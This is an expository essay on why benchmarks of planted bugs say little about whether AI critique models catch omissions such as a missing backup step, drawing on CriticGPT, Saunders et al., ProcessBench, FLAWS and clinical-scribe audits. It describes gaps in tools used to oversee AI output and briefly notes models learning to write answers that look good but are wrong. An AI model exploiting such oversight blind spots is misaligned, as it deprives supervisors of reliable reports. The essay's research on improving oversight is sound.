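# Why benchmarks of inserted bugs say little about whether critique models notice omissions

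## Omission flaws, planted flaws and how critique models are scored

A critique model is a language model that reads a task and an answer, then describes the answer's flaws. The answer may be a summary, proof, program or plan, and is often written by another language model. People who supervise AI systems use critiques to catch mistakes they would otherwise miss, either before relying on the work or while training the model that produced it.

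Researchers usually test a critique model by giving it work with a deliberately inserted flaw, such as an altered line of code, and counting how often it notices. But work can also be flawed because something is missing, such as a safety check or a warning. Researchers test for omissions much less often, and a model that reliably finds altered lines may or may not find missing steps.

### Why supervisors want critique models

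Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their output, which works only where people can judge it. Checking a long program takes time and expertise, and a model trained on hurried judgements may learn to write answers that look good but are wrong. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried critiques as a remedy. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a passage and to point out errors in such summaries. Human labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked without them. They state openly that the approach assumes a critique is easier to judge than the original work, and give the example of a bug in code, which is easier to verify than to find.

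The critic doesn't have to be the stronger model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first try wrote critiques for a model that solved about 72%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75%. But good critics are hard to train. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that when a critic is rewarded only if the other model's revised answer is correct, its ability to tell good answers from bad ones conflicts with its ability to give useful feedback, and it performs poorly.

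In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe that coding models soon produce more code than people can thoroughly review. The review model they describe handles more complex tasks than CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier critic. By October 2025 it was processing more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day.

### One plan, two flaws

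Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database table to a new one. An engineer asks a model for a plan and attaches the company's rule that nobody may change the live database without first backing it up. A sound plan might read:

1. Stop the application from writing to the database.
2. Back up the database.
3. Copy every row of `customers` into `customers_v2`.
4. Check that the two tables have the same number of rows.
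5. Point the application at `customers_v2` and restart it.

We can make two damaged copies. In one, step 3 copies the rows of `customers_test`, a table of invented records that the developers use for testing. In the other, step 2 is missing and the remaining four steps are renumbered.

The wrong table name is a *commission flaw*, meaning that something present in the work is wrong. The missing backup is an *omission flaw*, meaning that the work lacks something that the task, a source or a standard requires. Both are *planted flaws* because someone introduced them to test a reviewer. A planted flaw made by adding or altering text is an *inserted bug*, and one made by deleting required content is a *planted omission*. If the model had left out the backup on its own while writing the plan, the flaw would be *naturally occurring*.

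In the first copy, a reviewer can point to `customers_test`, so the flaw is *localisable*, meaning it belongs to a particular line, step or passage that one can quote. In the second copy, all four remaining steps are correct and the plan reads well.

### What the scores measure

For each item in a benchmark, the tester keeps an *answer key*, the list of flaws used to score the reviewer. Many benchmarks also include a *clean twin*, the same piece of work without the planted flaw. Here the five-step plan is the clean twin of both damaged copies.

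*Recall* is the share of the flaws in the answer key that the reviewer reports. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's reports that name real flaws. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags as flawed. For example, a critique model might review fifty damaged plans with one planted flaw each, together with their fifty clean twins, and make 45 reports. Thirty name a planted flaw and fifteen are baseless, and ten of the baseless ones fall on ten different clean twins. The model's recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%, its precision is 30 out of 45, or about 67%, and its false-alarm rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

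Recall on its own is easy to inflate. A model that writes "there is no backup step" under every plan will have perfect recall on missing backups, and the problem shows up only when the model is also tested on matching plans that include a backup step. Critique models can have this habit by design. Saunders and colleagues made their model produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used a separate score to decide whether the answer had any flaws.

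Some judges return a number instead of a list of complaints. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that check clinical notes, scores such judges by *paired discrimination*: how often the judge rates the flawed version below the clean one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that gives every plan 8 out of 10 gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip. This measure is generous because nobody has the clean version outside a test. The paper therefore treats the score as an upper limit on what the judge can do, and also reports how often the judge flags a single note with nothing to compare it to.

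How much recall to want depends on what false alarms cost. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They value a finding at

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

In an invented example, a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further fifteen. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 10 − 7.5 = 12.5 minutes. One with a 20% chance loses an average of 10 minutes (12 − 10 − 12 = −10), so the reviewer should leave it out.

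The verification term may well be larger for omissions. The engineer can check the complaint about `customers_test` by reading one line, but she has to read the whole plan to confirm that it has no backup step. That is quick for a four-step plan, but in a large codebase the missing safeguard might exist in some other file. The assumption that a named flaw is easy to verify seems safest when the flaw has a location.

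Each of these scores is also limited by its answer key. When Trębacz and colleagues measured how recall changes with computing budget, they used issues that people had already identified. As they point out, this meant they could not use the test to check whether any new issue the reviewer raised was correct.

### Where the definition gets difficult

The distinction between omission and commission is less clear than it looks in the migration plan. Suppose the engineer turns step 3 into a script, and line 12 converts each customer's email address to lower case. Some old records have no email address. The database stores a special value, null, in its place, and line 12 crashes when it tries to convert it. One reviewer writes that the script lacks a null check. Another writes that line 12 wrongly assumes that every customer has an email address. Both reviewers correctly describe the same flaw,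 the first as an omission and the second as a commission.

If that move always worked, the distinction would disappear. With the missing backup, it is a strain to call the copying step wrong for touching data that nobody has backed up, because the step does exactly what it should. A reasonable test is whether a reviewer could see the problem from the quoted text and its inputs alone, without referring to the requirement that the work fails to meet. Line 12 crashes on a record without an address, whatever the company's rules are, but the copying step has no comparable fault.

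A missing null check is perhaps an omission, but it can be tied to a specific place in the code, so a critique model may well find it the way it finds a wrong line. A model could therefore achieve high recall on omissions in a benchmark where most "omissions" are missing null checks and hardly any resemble the missing backup.

A missing rollback plan can't be traced to a faulty line. A rollback plan explains how to return to the old table if the new one causes problems, and the five-step plan above, the supposedly clean twin, doesn't have one. It is still clean under the company's rule, which requires only a backup. Under a stricter rule that also requires a way back, it has an omission flaw, and a critique model that complains about it is right, even though a tester using the original answer key would count the complaint as a false alarm.

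Whether a proof has an omission can depend on who will read it. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". The inference is valid, and mathematicians do not need it spelled out, but an examiner may want a first-year student to justify it. The same text then has an omission in an exam script but not in a journal. A reviewer can point to the gap between the two lines, although neither line is wrong. By contrast, a proof that goes from "a² is divisible by 4" to "a is divisible by 4" has a flaw of commission, because the conclusion does not follow (a = 2 is a counterexample) and no extra detail can make it follow.

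A piece of work is also right to leave many things out. Nobody would fault the migration plan for not naming the engineer's manager. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise clinical note can legitimately drop facts that came up in the consultation, but their benchmark still tests whether the note keeps the facts established in the transcript. They chose that standard because it is easier to measure, and they state explicitly that it is stricter than adequate clinical documentation.

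A sample item from Saunders and colleagues shows that whether something counts as an omission depends on the task. The passage is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be "Minecraft Steve", the task is to summarise the story's setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revised answer keeps the words "medieval kingdom" and adds the name of the game, which suggests that the flaw was an omission, although one could insist here too that the original words were false. If the task had been to summarise the king's character, the original answer would not have needed to mention the game.

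An omission flaw is something that a task, source or standard requires but the work lacks, while a commission flaw is somewhere in the work itself. Commissions depend on a standard too, since `customers_test` is wrong only because the task concerned real customers. But a reviewer can look for commissions by checking whether each line of the work is right. That check won't reveal a missing item unless the reviewer already has the requirements in mind, and many of them are usually unwritten. For example, people who ask for a migration plan rarely specify that their data must be kept.

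### The feature-positive effect

Psychologists have found a similar asymmetry in learning experiments, first with pigeons. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, describe the standard set-up. A bird sees two displays that share an element, such as a green light on the key it pecks, but only one has an extra feature, such as a small white square. Food follows the display with the square for some birds (the feature-positive arrangement) and the plain green display for the others (the feature-negative arrangement). In both arrangements, a bird can predict food from whether the square is present. Jenkins and Sainsbury found in 1969 that pigeons learn faster when the feature's presence predicts food than when its absence does. The difference can be large, and Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, reported that only the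 birds with the feature on the rewarded display learned to tell the displays apart.

Newman, Wolff and Hearst established the effect in human adults in 1980. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes a typical study of theirs. Participants saw cards with four symbols, guessed whether each was "good" or "not good", and learned after each guess whether they were right. For one group a card was good if it had a triangle, and for the other it was good if it had none. The first group needed 17.8 cards on average to work out the rule, and the second needed 62.9.

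*CONCEPTS*, a teaching page on a Tufts University website, illustrates the difficulty with a classroom version. Students see pairs of numbers, such as 147 and 239, then 724 and 639, then 947 and 865, and choose one from each pair. If the left-hand number is always correct, most students notice within ten trials that it contains a 4, but if the right-hand number is correct because it does not contain a 4, they will almost certainly not work out the rule in twenty.

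The effect varies from person to person. Rassin gave 82 students five puzzles of each type. On average, they solved 2.93 feature-positive puzzles and 2.52 feature-negative ones. About 40% of the students showed the effect and 20% showed the reverse.

Why it happens is less clear. One explanation for the pigeons is that the square predicts food better than the green light does. In the feature-positive arrangement, the square appears only when food is coming, whereas in the feature-negative one the bird has only the green light to respond to, and that light also appears on trials without food. Hearst and Wolff removed the pauses between trials so that the square's appearance for one group and its disappearance for another predicted food equally well, but the asymmetry persisted. In one condition, all seven birds that had to respond to an added square reached a 90% discrimination score by the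 fourth day, compared with one of the seven that had to respond to a deleted square. The deletion birds improved with training, but something about presence itself seems to help. For people, Rassin mentions the possibility that spotting a present symbol takes only recognition, while spotting an absent one requires recalling what used to be there. He adds that nobody had tested the explanations he lists.

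The same arrangement applies to benchmarks. The positive case is the flawed plan, which the reviewer has to pick out. With an inserted bug, the distinguishing feature is `customers_test`, which is in the flawed plan. With a planted omission, the distinguishing feature is the backup step, which is in the clean twin, so only the step's absence marks the other plan as flawed. A benchmark made up entirely of inserted bugs therefore contains only feature-positive items, the arrangement that pigeons and people usually find easier.

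This analogy concerns the design of tests and does not show that language models miss omissions for the reasons that animals do. The pigeons and the card-players were learning an unknown rule from feedback over many trials, whereas a critique model typically gets its instructions and one document. According to *Mechanisms of object recognition*, pigeons must learn to respond to rewarded displays before they can learn to hold back from unrewarded ones, and their advantage arises because a recurring feature on the rewarded displays speeds up the first stage. A model reading a single migration plan goes through no such stages. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether language models notice deleted text, hypothesizes that they miss omissions because their attention mechanism can attend to words in a document but has nothing to attend to where words are missing.

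The effect alone also doesn't tell us how human reviewers behave. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Knowing what a message to a patient should contain may be enough to remove the difference, even though physicians are presumably no quicker than anyone else to work out that a missing triangle makes a card good.

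## How critique benchmarks plant and record flaws

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is a useful example of how testers plant flaws because its developers describe the procedure step by step. The model, which belonged to the GPT-4 family and reviewed short pieces of Python, is now outdated, but newer benchmarks still plant flaws in much the same way and have some of the same trouble with omissions.

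### Tampering with code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, took programming questions from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, together with the answers that models had written. They kept answers that were at least half Python by line count, treated the largest block of code as the whole answer and discarded the text around it. Contractors then did what the team calls tampering:

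1. They edited the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. They wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They checked that a critique model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. They rated four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from their own explanation.

The check against a critique model was meant to make the bugs hard to find. The team did not strictly enforce it, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler to both researchers and critics. They also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, in case the edits left obvious signs. Small models struggled, which suggests that there were none.

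The team then trained a separate model to predict the contractors' ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. They held back some of the tampered programs as a test set, called Human Inserted Bugs. In the test, contractors saw a description of the planted bug and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a critique had pointed it out. This measure, which the team calls critique-bug inclusion, is a form of recall, judged against the explanation given by the contractor who planted the bug.

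CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent about fifty minutes on each program. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

### Where a missing item can drop out

This procedure can also plant omissions. Suppose an engineer's migration script backs up the database before it copies the customer records. A contractor can delete the backup line, write "the script changes the live database without backing it up", and confirm that a critique model sometimes misses the problem. Deleting a line is a form of tampering, and programmers do it routinely in mutation testing, where they make small changes to a program to see whether its tests fail.

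So CriticGPT's test set is not feature-positive by construction. The check against a critique model might even have favoured omissions. If critics overlook missing lines more often than wrong ones, a contractor will need fewer tries to get past the critic by deleting a line than by altering one. Still, omissions could have dropped out at several points.

A contractor who has to "introduce a bug" will probably think first of changing something that is there. Even a contractor who deletes something can only remove what the answer already contained. If ChatGPT habitually wrote migration scripts without rollback code, the contractor would have none to delete. The omissions a model makes most consistently are therefore the hardest to plant by deletion, though they are presumably among the ones a supervisor would most like to hear about.

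The team also discarded the text around the code before the contractors started. A model that supplies a script for deleting old files should perhaps warn the user to check the folder name first, and it would normally do so in that text. Without the text, a critic could neither credit the warning nor fairly complain that it was missing. The programs were also short, with training answers averaging between about 310 and 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the critic could not look through other files. This excludes cases where a safeguard is absent from one file but might exist in another.

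Contractors also explain the flaws in writing, and code reviewers usually comment on a line. A contractor who has deleted a null check may well write that line 12 crashes when a customer has no email address. The answer key then describes a commission flaw, even though the contractor made it by deletion. McAleese and colleagues mention no label recording whether an edit added, altered or removed code.

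The format of the critiques pulls the same way. CriticGPT quotes a passage of the answer, comments on it, then quotes another. The team strengthened this habit with a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search. The program makes the model begin a quotation and samples four continuations, keeps the two that score best, makes each begin another quotation, and repeats this for four rounds. That produces 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidate critiques. The program then picks the one with the highest value of

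predicted rating + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Each extra quotation thus raises a critique's score, unless the attached comment lowers the predicted rating too much. A complaint about something missing has to quote some other part of the text.

A critique can often tie an omission to specific code. In one published sample, an encryption function discards the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. CriticGPT quotes the code that discards the tag and comments that the message will not be verified. In another sample, it quotes the code that encrypts a message and comments that there is no error handling. (Critics can be wrong about absences too, and McAleese and colleagues concede that at least one comment on the first function is a hallucination.) Both omissions relate to particular lines, but a missing backup is harder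 to tie to one, and a missing rollback plan can hardly be tied to any.

The team's second test set, Human Detected Bugs, contains naturally occurring flaws. It consists of programming answers that a rater had marked down during ChatGPT's ordinary training, with a clear description of what was wrong. It therefore includes only flaws that somebody had already noticed, and can't be used to measure what raters missed. These flaws were also easier to catch than the planted bugs and less severe on average. If raters tend to overlook missing safeguards, the set will contain few such flaws, and a critic with the same weakness will score well. We don't know whether the raters had this weakness, and the physicians who reviewed patient messages in Biro's study did not.

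The share of inserted bugs that were omissions is unknown, and could be close to zero or a third. McAleese and colleagues give no breakdown by type of flaw in the main text or the appendix, and they did not release the dataset, because it came from data behind the production version of ChatGPT.

The share matters because the critic adapted to the bugs it saw. The team found that the version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone did relatively better on inserted bugs than on detected ones. They attribute this to the critic learning to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs, but they do not name the types. If missing checks were among them, training on planted bugs would have taught the critic not to report missing checks, and the main test would not have shown it.

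### The comprehensiveness rating

Contractors also rated how comprehensive each critique was on a scale from 1 to 7, based on whether there were "any clear and severe problems that the critique missed". A missing backup would count as such a problem, so in principle this rating covered omissions whether or not anyone had planted them.

A rater can mark a critique down for missing a problem only if the rater has thought of that problem. To score critique-bug inclusion, a contractor checks whether the critique mentions a flaw that has already been described in writing. To score comprehensiveness, the contractor must first find the flaw, which is the task critics were supposed to help people with. McAleese and colleagues worry that contractors "may struggle to spot important issues that critiques miss". Contractors also agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique had named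 the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive.

Comparing critiques side by side doesn't help with a blind spot that everyone shares. Raters saw four critiques of the same program, and the team turned the marks into preferences: a critique with a 2 for comprehensiveness beats one with a 1. They summarised overall preferences as Elo scores, the system that chess federations use, in which the chance that raters prefer critic A to critic B is

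1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Only the difference between the scores R_A and R_B matters. If all four critiques and the rater overlook the missing rollback plan, the omission doesn't affect any of the differences. The team also reports the proportion of critiques that raters judged comprehensive. This proportion doesn't depend on differences between scores, but an omission that the rater overlooks still doesn't lower it.

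The rating is useful for other purposes, such as showing that contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than contractors who worked alone. It measures how many problems a critique leaves out, but it counts only those a paid reviewer can see and does not separate wrong lines from missing ones.

### The case for planting

McAleese and colleagues considered training critics only on unedited answers, but they had good reasons not to. Raters respond to style as well as substance, and they may be unable to check an obscure complaint. Many answers have no serious flaw, so ratings of their critiques teach the critic little. A planted bug with a written description gives raters something definite to look for. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of a poorly rated real answer was better, and they agreed significantly more when the program had a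 known planted bug.

Training on planted bugs also made models better critics. Models that the team trained without tampered code did much worse on real, detected bugs as well as on inserted ones. This evidence is a little weaker than the rest because the team used GPT-4 to imitate the human raters, but it counts against the view that planting flaws is simply a mistake.

The authors call the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors a "key issue" and suggest training models to insert more realistic bugs. They add that real bugs can spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they had not studied such cases.

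These arguments for planting flaws apply equally to omissions and commissions, because the advantages come from having a written answer key. If a contractor deletes the backup and records the deletion, raters can check a critique for "no backup" as easily as for "wrong table".

### Planted omissions in summaries

OpenAI had planted omissions two years before CriticGPT, when Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write deliberately misleading summaries. The instructions suggested two kinds of flaw: accuracy flaws, which contradict the passage in a way that is hard to spot, and coverage flaws, which leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The labellers then wrote down the "intended critique", the complaint that a good reviewer should make.

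The study also gave labellers a way to record omissions. They categorised each critique as coverage, accuracy, coherence or other. In one version of the task, they also had to highlight the relevant text. For an accuracy critique this was in the summary, and for a coverage critique it was in the original passage, which contained the missing detail. This method requires a source document. A migration plan has no passage to highlight unless somebody has written the requirement down.

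The appendix gives ten randomly chosen examples of the flaws labellers planted. Five of the intended critiques are about coverage, four about accuracy and one about coherence. Of the five misleading summaries with coverage flaws, only two are the honest summary with one sentence deleted. Two others read "No answer", although the passage does address the question. ("No answer" is sometimes correct, since labellers also wrote questions that the passage did not cover.) The fifth replaces a detailed account of earthquake prediction with the flat statement that earthquakes can't be predicted.

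In one of those two, the summary lists the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury, and the deleted sentence says that the Treasury has almost fifty responsibilities. Neither reviewer noticed the omission, with or without the model's help. Both complained instead about the details on the Customs and Excise division, and they gave the damaged summary 6 and 5 out of 7, the same marks the honest version got from its own two reviewers.

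The other concerns an article about a woman whose conversion to Judaism a rabbi revoked because she wore trousers and left her hair uncovered. The misleading summary leaves out that reason. The unassisted reviewer said vaguely that the summary could include more details, such as hair. The assisted reviewer used a critique in which the model quoted a different sentence, called it incorrect and supplied the missing reason as a correction. This reviewer filed the critique under accuracy.

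By contrast, reviewers easily saw that "No answer" was inadequate, though one of them called it an accuracy flaw. Ten examples can't establish a rate, and these came only from cases in which reviewers had used at least one of the model's critiques. But they show that a "coverage" flaw can be anything from a missing answer to one missing sentence, so a single recall figure for coverage would be hard to interpret without knowing the mix of omissions.

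Saunders and colleagues don't report a separate rate for omissions. Reviewers found the intended critique 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it (each figure has a standard error of about five points), but both figures pool all the planted flaws. If half of the flaws were omissions, reviewers could have reached 45% by finding 60% of the accuracy flaws and 30% of the omissions, or the reverse. The team released the misleading summaries with their intended critiques, and the published examples carry category labels, so someone could probably calculate the separate rates.

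They do report categories for the critiques that reviewers wrote. Reviewers wrote more critiques in every category when they had help from the model, and coverage critiques increased the most. Most of the model's own critiques were about coverage. It wrote eight critiques of one summary of Noël Oakeshott's life, and seven were about something missing, mostly her children's names. Labellers accepted six of those seven and rejected the complaint that the summary leaves out her father's opposition to her marriage.

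A critique model trained on many coverage complaints will evidently make many of its own. That is some reason for optimism about training, but the number of complaints doesn't measure recall, because a model can point out that every biography omits the children's names and still miss the one omission that matters.

The study also included a much clearer test of omissions. In one of several artificial tasks, models put a list of words into alphabetical order and then criticised the result. A valid critique could name a missing word, an extra word or two neighbouring words in the wrong order, and a program could check it with certainty because the original list was available. The results for this task combine all three kinds of error.

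### Labelling the first wrong step

Mathematics benchmarks often record a flaw by numbering the steps of a solution and marking the first wrong one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., 2024) does this for 3,400 solutions, many of them to competition-level problems. Language models wrote the solutions, so the flaws occurred naturally, and human experts marked them. A critique model has to give the number of the first wrong step or state that there isn't one, and scoring only requires comparing its answer with the experts' answer.

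A missing step has no number for an annotator to record. In the migration plan without a backup, an annotator might mark the copying step, because it is the first step that required a backup. This convention is sensible, but it records a correct step as faulty. It also doesn't work for the missing rollback plan, because none of the steps depends on it. Marking the last step would be arbitrary, and marking none would record the plan as correct.

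Omissions are easier to record in mathematical solutions, because these end with a conclusion. Suppose a proof that n² + n is always even covers only even values of n. Every line may be correct until the last, "so n² + n is even for every whole number n", which is a wrong step because it doesn't follow from the earlier lines. The guidelines for *ProcessBench* count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. A model can therefore get credit there for noticing an omission, as long as it attaches the omission to the right step. Plans and programs usually have no closing line that claims completeness, so their omissions can't be tied to a step in this way.

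The method also stops at the first error. If a solution has an arithmetic slip in step 2 and omits a case in step 6, the answer key records only the slip. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a mistake may invalidate everything after it. It would work poorly for reviewing a plan in which a wrong table name and a missing backup are separate problems.

Song and colleagues (2025) labelled every step in *PRMBench*. They had a language model introduce nine types of flaw into correct mathematical solutions and scored each type separately. One type is reasoning that lacks a necessary condition. This comes closest to a separate omission score among the designs discussed here, but the reviewer still has to flag a step, so it covers only omissions that make a step faulty. *DeltaBench* (He and colleagues, 2025) uses larger units. Annotators divided long stretches of model-written reasoning into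 sections and marked the faulty ones. An omission can count there if it makes a section faulty.

The five datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) use several kinds of label. In two, covering science and applied mathematics, a model drafted the flawed solutions, and people checked or rewrote them and recorded the first error. The experts working on the science questions were instructed to give each solution a clear and unambiguous first error. In a third dataset, two or three experts judged every sentence of model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and noted any that were illogical, untrue or misleading. An argument that leaves out a decisive fact may contain no such sentence.

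Even a carefully prepared first error can be hard to agree on. Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded one in 93% of the applied mathematics solutions but only 74% of the science ones, even though the flaws were supposed to have a definite location and the model had the correct version to compare against. Annotators would presumably disagree more if they had to mark one step as the location of a missing backup.

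The medical dataset has no such constraint. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question reading GPT-4's answers to difficult exam questions and explaining in their own words what was wrong with the reasoning. A clinician who thinks the model failed to consider a diagnosis can write that. But free text is hard to score. When the researchers treated one clinician as the reviewer and compared that clinician's comments with the recorded ones, they judged only 34% equivalent. Some of the difference is real disagreement about medicine, and some may come from clinicians picking out different faults in the same argument.

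The remaining dataset contains short Python programs into which GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug. The researchers confirmed each bug by running the program on test cases but had no reliable description of it. They could therefore score whether a reviewer judged the program correct, but not whether it found the bug. None of the five datasets has a separate score for omissions.

### Newer designs compared

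In *RealCritic*, by Tang and colleagues (2025), the critique model reads another model's solution, criticises it and writes a corrected one. The critique counts as good if the correction reaches the right answer. This method needs no answer key of flaws, so nobody has to pin an omission to a line, but nobody records what the flaw was either. A missing safeguard also often leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a migration without a backup ends with the same table as one with a backup, unless something goes wrong.

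Researchers who test AI reviewers of scientific papers have mostly returned to planting errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite passages of machine-learning papers to invalidate one of each paper's central claims, producing 713 damaged papers. The reviewer returns a ranked list of passages that may contain the error. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, included the right passage in its top ten for 39% of the papers and in its top three for 19%.

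A flaw planted in FLAWS could be a deletion, such as the removal of an assumption that a theorem needs. But the flaw has to be fatal, and the reviewer has to answer with a piece of text from the paper. Xi and colleagues set aside the kind of "limitations" covered by an earlier benchmark, such as a lack of thorough ablation studies (experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter), because these don't immediately invalidate a paper. This may make the answer key cleaner, but it excludes missing experiments, which are among the omissions that human referees complain about.

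*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these designs and the most explicit about its scope. The researchers planted 357 errors in fifteen astrophysics papers and fifteen machine-learning papers, using only errors that are "objective, localisable". The errors concern citations, numbers, mathematics or "general issues", at three levels of severity. The researchers explicitly exclude missing controls and the adequacy of experiments, on the grounds that these are harder to quantify and generally lack a clear ground truth.

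The table compares these designs with the two OpenAI studies. It covers only the benchmarks discussed in this section.

| Design | Source of flaws | Unit labelled | Room for an omission? | Separate omission score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Misleading summaries by people; ordinary summaries by people and models | Written critique with a category | Yes, as a coverage flaw | For critiques that reviewers wrote, but not for planted flaws |
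| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors' edits; bugs that raters had noticed | Written description of a bug | Yes, if a contractor deleted code or a rater noticed a gap | No |
| *ProcessBench* | Model-written mathematics | First wrong step | Only as a fault in a step | No |
| *PRMBench* | A model's edits to correct mathematics | Every step | As a step that lacks a condition | Yes, for missing conditions |
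| *DeltaBench* | Long model-written reasoning | Section | Only as a fault in a section | No |
| *RealCritic* | Model-written solutions | None; the corrected answer decides | No | No |
| Recchia and colleagues | Mixed: planted and natural | First wrong step, sentence or written comment | Freely in the medical comments; elsewhere mainly as a faulty step or sentence | No |
| Xi and colleagues | Models' edits to papers | Passage | Only if a passage shows it | No |
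| Zubeldia and colleagues | Models' edits to papers | Single edit | Only through small deletions within a statement | No |

Benchmarks of natural flaws have the same problem. *ProcessBench* and *DeltaBench* contain mistakes that models made on their own, but their labels can't record a missing rollback plan any better than those in FLAWS can. The way flaws are labelled is at least as much of an obstacle as planting them. Saunders and colleagues planted their flaws but could still record omissions, because labellers could describe a flaw in words and give it a category.

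Zubeldia and colleagues publish an example of each of the 33 kinds of error they planted, so readers can check how closely the edits resemble omissions. Most of the examples change or add a number, a symbol or a claim. Three delete words or part of a formula. The first removes a correction of 8.7 from an equation, which makes it wrong. The second deletes the restriction to "several leptonic channels" (some of the ways in which dark matter particles might annihilate) from a cited result, which makes the claim too broad. The third deletes "Schechter-like" from the description of a model, which leaves the description true but less informative. This is probably the closest of the 33 to a pure omission, but a reviewer can still find the incomplete description in a particular sentence and compare it with the paper it cites.

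The team also created an omission by adding a remark that shorter baselines had performed badly "in our preliminary checks" to a paper that reports no such checks. A reviewer has to notice that the evidence is missing, but can learn from the added phrase what to look for. Skepthical, a reviewing system that the same team built, has instructions to match every reported result to a figure, table or other object in the paper. This is enumerate-then-check with a list taken from the paper. It can expose evidence that a paper mentions without providing, but it doesn't help find a missing control experiment that the paper never mentions.

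Skepthical caught 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. On "general issues" it reached 82% and 84%. That category consists of typos, broken references, contradictions, unsupported generalisations and invented evidence. It does not include missing experiments, though its name might suggest that it does.

This benchmark gives reviewers very little credit for pointing out a real omission. The detection score counts only planted errors. On the clean copies, a panel of models and some automatic checks sort each complaint into confirmed, false or ambiguous. The false-positive rate is the share of complaints that are false, whereas the false-alarm rate counts papers. If a reviewer correctly observes that a clean paper lacks a control, the complaint only lowers the false-positive rate slightly.

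The authors' data give some support to their reason for leaving out missing controls. Three judge models decided whether a review had found a planted error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58 when judges had to decide, without an answer key, whether a general complaint about a clean paper was justified. McAleese and colleagues had found the same pattern among human raters two years earlier.

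The low agreement was on complaints that had no answer key. If someone deletes the description of a control experiment from a paper, along with the results that depend on it, the original paper shows what is missing, so the judges know what to look for. But the original doesn't establish whether the paper needed the control. To determine that, a tester would have to ask an expert in the field or choose controls that a published standard requires.

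## How common omissions are in real output

Clinical notes are a convenient place to count omissions that nobody inserted deliberately. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, so an auditor can compare the draft with a recording or transcript. The auditor can then tell what the note could have included, but not how much of it the note needed.

### Audits of AI-written notes

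Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial AI scribes. They turned eleven real outpatient visits into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud as doctor and patient while a scribe listened. The scribes produced 44 draft notes. The residents looked for errors, and two reviewers sorted these into omissions (missing "key information"), additions, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Omissions made up 55 of one product's 66 errors (83%) and 33 of the other's 61 (54%).

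In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) found that omissions made up an even higher share of errors, though with a model that is now outdated. They gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated visits, three times each, with a one-line request for a note in a standard format. Two raters checked the 42 notes against lists of the facts each should contain. They found an average of 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions. In a pneumonia case, for example, the model failed to record that the patient should be admitted to hospital.

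In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played five digital scribes recordings of 14 simulated visits and graded the notes in a similar way. The scribes missed or misreported about 26% of the listed facts, and omissions averaged 76.3% of the errors.

These audits are less independent than they look. Anderson and colleagues reused the lists of facts from the ChatGPT-4 study, the two studies share two authors, and Biro also worked on Anderson's. The lists also affect how many omissions raters count. A rater with a list is doing enumerate-then-check by hand, which should be a good way to find omissions but can lead the rater to penalise a note for leaving out something a sensible doctor would also leave out. Biro's residents had no list, and one of the two products in that audit had the lowest omission share of the three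 audits. The other had 83%, though, so the lists can't explain much of the difference in omission share.

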